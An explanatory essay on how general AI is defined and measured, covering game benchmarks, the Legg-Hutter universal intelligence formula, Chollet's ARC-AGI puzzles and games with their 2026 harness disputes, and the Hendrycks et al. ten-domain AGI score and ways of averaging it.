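Skill at one game is also a poor guide to skill at others. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) set leading language models from February 2026 against one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to find the secret werewolves among them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it folded too readily. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won at poker and came fourth at chess. For the ten models that played both games, the correlation between the two rankings works out at about 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Luck can't explain the poker results, since each model played about 180,000 hands and the models played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time.

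In the chess games, the models also attempted illegal moves, a weakness that no ordinary chess program has. They received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and the weaker models often made more than ten illegal attempts in a game. Most of these attempts came in the second half, after the positions had moved away from openings the models had probably memorised. A common error was leaving their own king in check. Although these models can explain the rules of chess, they couldn't always apply them. The best Gemini model averaged fewer than one illegal attempt in five games, so the weakness seems to be disappearing.

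### Testing systems on the games people play

Games that a system has never seen are a better test of learning. Ying and colleagues propose testing AI on "all conceivable human games", meaning every game that people might design for other people to enjoy, with more weight on games that people are more likely to create. This avoids averaging over every possible problem, which would make all learners equal, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. It also ties the standard to human abilities. They argue that games are miniatures of real activities and together exercise nearly every human skill, so a machine that could learn any of them as well as a person would have to be broadly intelligent.

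Nobody can test a machine on every conceivable game, so Ying and colleagues built a sample. They selected 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, had a language model write simplified versions, and corrected these by playing them. They published only a tenth of the games, so that developers couldn't train on the rest. Then 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 played as well. Because the models were too slow to react in real time, the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. The models could also keep written notes.

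The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. Ying and colleagues calculated this by setting the median person's score on each game to 100, raising any model score below 1 to 1, and taking the geometric mean across the 100 games (the hundredth root of the product of the scores). The geometric mean penalises failures heavily. A model that equalled the median person on two thirds of the games and made no progress on the rest would score about 22. If it reached only 20% of the human level on those two thirds, it would score about 7. The actual results were close to this second case, as the models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and reached 10 to 30% of the human level on most of the others.

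Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason, because the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games. They struggled most with games that depend on memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. They came close to human level mainly on games that rely heavily on a single ability, so combining abilities may be a large part of the problem.

The result is good evidence that the broad systems of 2025 were weak general learners, at least at video games. It may not hold for newer models, since scores on ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games, rose steeply during 2026. The human standard is also a little uncertain, because only about 11 people played each game. Most of them had probably played similar games for years, so people and models came with different experience even though both got the same two minutes.

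A harder objection is that games may not represent the rest of life as well as the proposal assumes. The sample consists mostly of casual games, and its makers excluded any that take long to play or need much specialised knowledge. They plan to add longer and more complicated games. But in almost any game, players can see how well they are doing and start again with nothing lost, as they can in programming contests and mathematics problems. A machine that mastered every human game would be a remarkable general learner, but it might still be bad at work where mistakes are permanent and no one measures how well it is doing.

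### The systems compared

Each "yes" in the table is a matter of degree, and a "yes" in one column doesn't imply a "yes" in the next. The last column matters most for definitions of general AI that require the ability to learn.

| System | One training procedure for many tasks | One trained system for many tasks | Learns unfamiliar tasks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | No | No |
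| DQN | Yes, 49 Atari games | No | No |
| Agent57 | Yes, 57 Atari games | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes, three board games | No | No |
| MuZero | Yes, board games and Atari games | No | No |
| General game players | No, mostly built by hand | Yes, any game stated in the right language | Yes, but only such games, and only with the rules |
| Gato | Yes | Yes, 604 tasks | Doubtful; its successor RoboCat needed demonstrations and further training |
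| Queen | Tried only on chess | No, only playing chess and explaining it | No |
| Large language models | Yes | Yes, a very wide range | Partly; often if the task can be described in words, but poorly at new video games in 2025 |

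## Generality as learning new tasks efficiently

A system that performs thousands of tasks may still be slow to learn another, so anyone who thinks general AI must be able to learn needs a way to measure learning. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet argued in 2019 that a measure must also account for what a system was given beforehand, and he designed puzzles to test this. AI models initially failed three generations of these tests but have since scored above 95% on each, which raises the question of how much such a score shows.

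### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter summed up existing definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

*π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers all environments that a computer program could produce. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which is at most 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

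Suppose there are only three environments, each with two buttons. One agent always presses the left button. The other tries both and looks for a pattern. It loses some reward at the start by doing this, so it gets 0.75 in each environment.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Left-presser's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
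| The right button always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The paying button alternates | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The left-presser is perfect in one environment, but the learner has the higher total because it does fairly well in all of them. The weights are necessary because if every environment counted equally, the no-free-lunch theorems would apply and learning would be no better than guessing. The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that is much like Bostrom's perfect Bayesian agent and gets the highest possible score.

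Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without any sign that they will never stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value, and they propose a practical substitute. They generate random programs, use them as environments, and average the agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the average already gives simpler environments more weight.

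Complexity also depends on the programming language, or reference machine, used to write the programs. In a language where "the left button always pays" takes one bit and the other two environments take six each, the left-presser scores 0.51 and the learner 0.40, so the order reverses. Switching languages can change a complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That change is relatively small for very complex environments, but a translator of only 100 bits allows weights to change by a factor of up to 2^100. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any agent a program could implement, there is a language in which it scores as close as one likes to the maximum.

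Another problem with the weighting is that skill in any one complex environment counts for almost nothing. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, about as long as two lines of text, gets a weight of roughly 10^−301. There are so many environments of that length that together they still count for something, but running a hospital would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so skill at it would add even less. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems right, at least for measuring progress. Even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, simple environments aren't necessarily the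 ones in which we want a machine to do well.

The formula also counts only the reward an agent gets, not how the agent became good at getting it. If programmers stored the best actions for a million environments in a table, their program could outscore one that had to work out the actions itself.

### What it costs to become skilled

Chollet, then an engineer at Google, took up this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task through built-in knowledge or practice. Deep Blue got its skill from built-in knowledge and Agent57 from practice, but neither became any better at learning something else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the knowledge and practice it was given.

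The definition uses four further terms. The scope is the range of tasks over which we are measuring. Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. Chollet measures it by taking the shortest program that does perfectly in practice and asking how much of a full solution that program leaves out. Without some weights for the value of each task and the likelihood of each course of training, his formula is:

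*intelligence = average over the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]*

Suppose two programs reach full skill, written as 1, at a task with a difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors worth 0.2 of the solution. One learns the rest from experience worth 0.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The other has to see the same things many times before it learns them, and its experience adds up to 4.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. The first is five times as intelligent by this measure, even though the two are equally skilled. If the shortest program for the practice examples also solved the test, the difficulty would be zero and both would score zero, however well they performed.

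These quantities again depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. Chollet's practical solution was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry, and the difference between inside and outside. People have this knowledge without special training, so they start from roughly the same priors. Each puzzle provides only a handful of examples.

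The following puzzle is invented and smaller than most real ones but works the same way. G stands for green, Y for yellow and a dot for black. The solver sees two examples and has to produce the answer on the right.

```
      Example 1                 Example 2                   Test
  input      output         input      output         input      answer
. . . . .   . . . . .     . . . . .   . . . . .     G G G G .   G G G G .
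G G G G .   G G G G .     . G G G .   . G G G .     G . . G .   G Y Y G .
G . . G .   G Y Y G .     . G . G .   . G . G .     G . . G .   G Y Y G .
G G G G .   G G G G .     . G . G .   . G . G .     G G G G .   G G G G .
. . . . .   . . . . .     . . . . .   . . . . .     . . . . .   . . . . .
```

The natural rule that fits both examples is to colour whatever the green cells completely enclose, and applying it gives the answer. The first example alone also fits a rule of colouring any black cell that lies between two green cells in its row. The second example rules this out, because two such cells stay black inside an arch that is open at the bottom.

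Here the experience is two pairs of grids. The main prior is the idea of an enclosed space. Without it, a solver would have to choose among 10^25 possible grids (ARC uses ten colours). The test goes beyond the examples because its shape is a different size, so copying an earlier output or colouring the same cells fails. The scope is all puzzles of this type. Each has its own rule, so remembering one rule helps little with the others.

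Chollet's definition has drawn admiration, but also doubts that it is complete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more specific worry that a benchmark built on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. It also points out that, under this definition, a system could know more than any educated adult and still count as hardly intelligent. That result is intended, but an employer might reasonably want the knowledgeable system anyway.

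### Two rounds of grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run contests on the puzzles, traces the history from a 2020 competition that attracted 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of operations that people had written for it, so in Chollet's terms much of its skill came from its priors. In 2024 the best score in the contest rose to 53.5% through test-time training, in which a neural network keeps adjusting its weights on the examples of the puzzle it is solving. OpenAI's o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before they answer, then made further progress. Language models that answer without such reasoning were still doing poorly in March 2026.

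Accuracy alone does not measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this work, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid as the older puzzles, but its rules take several steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the older ones. ARC Prize (2025) announced that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people, while language models without extended reasoning scored 0%. eWeek reported scores from the launch including 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. o3 scored about 3% that spring. The best entry in the 2025 contest, from a team at Nvidia, reached 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6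 had reached 92.5%.

Much of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a fixed colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions didn't mention ARC or the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to colours, as in "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles in the first two versions are similar enough to the published ones for this to work, and the Nvidia team openly used computer-generated puzzles.

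Gemini's knowledge of the colour code shows that its training included ARC puzzles, but not how many points they added to its score. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a test of learning efficiency, because unless we know how much relevant experience a model has had, we can't tell whether 92.5% reflects efficient learning or a great deal of practice.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few keys and perhaps a pointer. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The models' instructions do tell them that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

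ARC Prize tried harder this time to prevent useful practice. It published only 25 games and kept 110 back, half for testing commercial models and half for its own contest. The hidden games are harder and are meant to differ in kind from the published ones. To check that two games are different enough, the designers write one program that solves both and compare its length with the combined length of two separate programs. If the joint program is less than half as long, the games are probably too similar. This test is a practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

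The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people took:

*level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

A system that beats the human figure can score slightly above 1 on a level. Later levels are harder and count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and a model finishes the first level in 10 actions, the second and third in 20 each, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels.

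A model that played only the first level of every such game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. At the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, so the best models could barely get through the introductory levels. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The 100% human score that ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch doesn't describe the average person. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished. The human figure for each level is the median among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the published games.

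Scores began to rise in the summer. The table combines ARC Prize's separate reports and its *Results*, a running list that gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness (the software around the model).

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
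| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The list puts GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its result on the more favourable harness. The leading models' November scores probably come from similar harnesses, so they may not be comparable with 62.7%.

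### What a model may remember

The dispute about harnesses began when ARC Prize decided, with good reason, to test all models through the same minimal interface. Early on, it had hired researchers to build harnesses with a few of the published games in mind. With one such harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The people who built the harness had evidently supplied the understanding needed for the first game, and it didn't transfer to the second.

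OpenAI objected that the minimal interface was distorting the results. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the company's models think in private before they act, and that the official harness deleted these thoughts after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the published games, up from 13.3%, while writing about a sixth as much text.

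Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. However, the headline's claim is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's 38.3% is for the published games, while Opus 5's 30.2% is for the hidden ones, which are harder. With the official harness, Sol's score on the hidden games was a little under 60% of its score on the published ones. If the same proportion held for the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the hidden games, below Opus 5.

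In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, of which these are three:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
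|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. Oddly, on the Standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning than with a little. A model that can't reason in private may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard score depends partly on where a model writes its reasoning.

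Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that rival developers have no access to the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true if anyone can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models. TNW is right that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8% mixes two harnesses, and that the proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

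The adapter seems fair as a test of learning. A person playing one of these games doesn't forget the reason for each move right after making it. And unlike a harness with strategies written by people, the adapter gives the model no information about the game that it didn't work out for itself. ARC Prize still thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed with only its own notes, and the Standard harness has the advantage of treating every company's models alike. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

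### What the rise shows

Better memory can't account for most of the improvement, because with the memory setup held fixed, the newer OpenAI model scored more than 50 points higher than the one before it. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With memory preserved, the older model scored 38.3% on the easier published games, and the newer one scored at least 96.7% on the hidden games.

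Astra also needed surprisingly little exploration. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might solve the games but would still need many more actions than people. The result is stronger evidence because it contradicted a prediction by the people who designed the test. Astra's notes show that it built a model of each game. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its planned moves, and updated this as it played.

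Models can't have memorised solutions to hidden games, but training on similar games is harder to rule out. A company could train a model on thousands of invented games with coloured grids, a few keys and an unstated goal. ARC Prize says it discounts direct targeting "to the extent possible", but it can't know from outside what was in a model's training.

Chollet's definition counts such practice as experience, and a system that reaches a given level of skill with more experience is less intelligent. But the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions inside the game, so two systems can get the same score although one learns quickly and the other was well prepared. People come prepared too, and nobody knows how to compare their preparation with a model's on one scale. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system learns efficiently within a game, which is only part of what Chollet defined.

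The scoring rule also doesn't count thinking, so a model can try out a thousand moves in its reasoning and be scored only on the one it makes. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra is therefore as efficient as a person in the actions it takes, but not yet in cost. Prices for AI have tended to fall quickly, so this gap may not last.

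Scores on the two latest versions of the benchmark give a rough idea of how well learning in one format carries over to another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles and 2.55% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.44% on the games. Different harnesses may explain some of the contrast, but a high score on the puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee much ability to learn a simple game. At least for ARC-AGI-2, this supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a high score may reflect aptitude for one class of puzzle, and the same could turn out to be true of the games.

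Results on office work give some reason to think so. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI says the new Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. That is a strict standard, and people might not meet it either. But the same generation of models has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so that score is a poor guide to how reliably they do other work.

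Real gains in learning probably explain the largest part of the game results, with memory also helping and practice contributing an unknown amount. An informative next test would use games that other people designed for another purpose, such as the hidden ones that Ying and colleagues built.

### Whether the bar keeps moving

ARC Prize and OpenAI interpret Astra's result differently. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying the model is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". At the launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but states that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It argues that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world because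 they have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. Knoop added that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking.

One could reply that ARC Prize moves the bar whenever a model clears it. It was already working on a fourth version in July, when The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that low scores on the third were temporary and would rise with better memory. OpenAI's experiment with retained reasoning showed later that month that this was a good guess. *ARC-AGI-3* itself describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target".

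The charge of unfairness is weak, because ARC Prize said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But if every version tests only what current models can't do, a low score shows that something is missing, but no single result could establish that a machine is generally intelligent, because a high score means only that it is time for another version.

Chollet has proposed ending the ARC-AGI series when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. At that point, he says, general AI will have arrived. By this standard, how long each test lasts is more informative than the scores. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Lifetimes would shrink like this if people were running out of such tasks, but also if companies were simply paying more attention to a famous benchmark.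 To tell which is happening, outsiders could invent new tasks and immediately try them on existing models, before companies have had time to prepare.

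## Generality as breadth across human abilities

A model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may still forget a conversation by the next day or fail to follow a film. Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns, and his puzzles test this on a narrow range of material. Other researchers measure how much of the range of human abilities a machine covers.

### Tests of the whole person

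In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may raise any subject, so the test requires breadth without anyone having to list the abilities a machine needs. But it leaves out abilities that typed conversation doesn't show, such as sight, hearing and remembering the judge a week later. It also rewards pretence, since a machine has to hide abilities that people lack, such as multiplying large numbers instantly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the model was given a persona.

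In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test instead. A machine passes if it can do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test covers long projects and physical work, but not what people do only for themselves. The fraction could also rise without any machine becoming more general, because a thousand specialised machines could do a thousand jobs. Nilsson saw this and wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could be taught any job, but the fraction alone doesn't show whether they have. Failing either test also doesn't show which abilities a machine lacks.

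### Levels of performance and degrees of breadth

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates performance and breadth separately. It has five levels of performance: Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (as good as the median adult with the relevant skill), Expert (90th percentile), Virtuoso (99th percentile) and Superhuman (better than everyone). It rates Deep Blue as Virtuoso but narrow and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only Emerging, so neither ranks above the other on both measures.

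In the later DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) explain that the framework treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. However, the framework's scale for breadth had only two values, narrow and general. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replaced these with five degrees, from a system for a single task to one as versatile as a person. On their scale, Gato no longer has to be grouped with either Deep Blue or a complete general AI.

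Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of several properties of an AI agent, separate from its autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe agents along five dimensions, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour but not breadth. Separating generality from autonomy makes sense because a robot vacuum cleaner can work unsupervised for months and still do only one task.

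A scale with five degrees is better than one with two, but placing a system on it still means counting the system's tasks, and there is no natural way to count them. Translation between 100 languages could be one task or 9,900, one for each pair of source and target languages. Psychologists have a list of abilities, drawn up for another purpose, that would help with this.

### Ten domains and a score

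*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now rely on. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words tend to know many facts, so both belong to a broad ability called knowledge. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow ones at the bottom.

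One standard version has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and based their ten domains on the rest. The domains don't correspond exactly to the remaining abilities. For instance, long-term storage and retrieval is one ability in that version but two domains in the definition.

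Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. The table gives one or two examples of what each domain tests, and the scores of two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Examples of tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a missing letter; find a fact in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
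| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates; infer a card-sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Extend and reverse a list; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally; spot an impossible event in a video | 0 | 4 |
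| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning has four points for induction (finding a rule from examples), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adapting to feedback. Memory retrieval has six points for producing ideas fluently and four for not inventing facts. One question about invented facts is what Napoleon's key strategy was in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Both models got four points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

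The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it hard for companies to train for the exact questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword questions in case a model has seen them. But two careful graders may give the same model different scores, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.

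A score of 100% would not mean that a machine could do every job, because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill and specialised professional knowledge. They present their definition as a measure of human-level AI, not as a prediction of automation. The standard is still demanding for a person, since 100% requires mastery of all ten domains, not merely a college degree. Factual knowledge can earn at most 10 points, so although GPT-5's factual knowledge far exceeds any human's, it can't completely hide the model's other weaknesses.

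Of the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, ten came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Reasoning added seven and mathematics six. Progress was broader than the mathematics results alone suggest, but very uneven, with no gain in long-term memory or speed.

### The missing points

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine where GPT-5 lost its 43 points and what it would take to gain them. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. They distinguish ordinary research and engineering from "standard breakthroughs", such as the first reasoning models, and from much rarer changes on the scale of the transformer. They expect ordinary work to close most of the gaps because scores were already rising fast. GPT-4o scored 43.8% on one set of spatial reasoning problems, and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. The human average was 88.9%. But the best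 models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

They think long-term memory storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, since a model stops learning when its training ends. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Much of that forecast depends on memory, where both models had scored zero, so there was no trend to extend.

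One weakness can cost a model points in several domains. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that poor vision probably caused most of the models' remaining trouble with reasoning. If so, better vision could have raised GPT-5's score by as many as 11 points: six for visual processing, three for working memory and two for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another, but readers who treat the ten scores as separate findings may mistake one problem for several.

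In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the 2025 scores. We can partly guess how newer models would do. GPT-5 lost its reasoning points on finding rules, and models have since scored above 90% on Chollet's ARC-AGI-2 and close to 100% on his ARC-AGI-3. But full marks for reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%, so by this definition the steep rise on Chollet's tests was a small part of what remained. The true scores of 2026 models are probably above 60%, since they have improved in other ways too, but OpenAI claims the lead for GPT-6 Astra in fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and science, which don't correspond to the domains where most of the missing points are.

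### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, which would in effect leave it with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. He wants a total that falls sharply when the scores are very uneven.

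Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth. There are three common ways to average these scores:

*arithmetic mean = (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 = 82*

*geometric mean = (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 72*

*harmonic mean = 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10) = 50*

The harmonic mean works like an average speed over equal distances. If you drive nine stretches of road at 90 km/h and a tenth stretch of the same length at 10 km/h, the slow stretch takes as long as the other nine together, and your average speed is 50 km/h.

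The appropriate mean depends on how tasks use the abilities. If each task needed only one ability, and all ten were needed equally often, the system would do nine tenths of its tasks well, and the arithmetic mean would describe it fairly. If every task needed all ten, the weak one would limit performance on every task, and even the harmonic mean might overstate the system's ability. Real work falls somewhere between these two cases, but nobody has measured where.

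Fourati doesn't choose one mean. All three belong to a family with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

*M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)*

Here the *s* values are the ten scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0 but approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the more a weak score counts. Fourati averages *M* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

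| Profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. His measure gives a much lower estimate of GPT-5's progress toward general AI, but a larger relative improvement over GPT-4.

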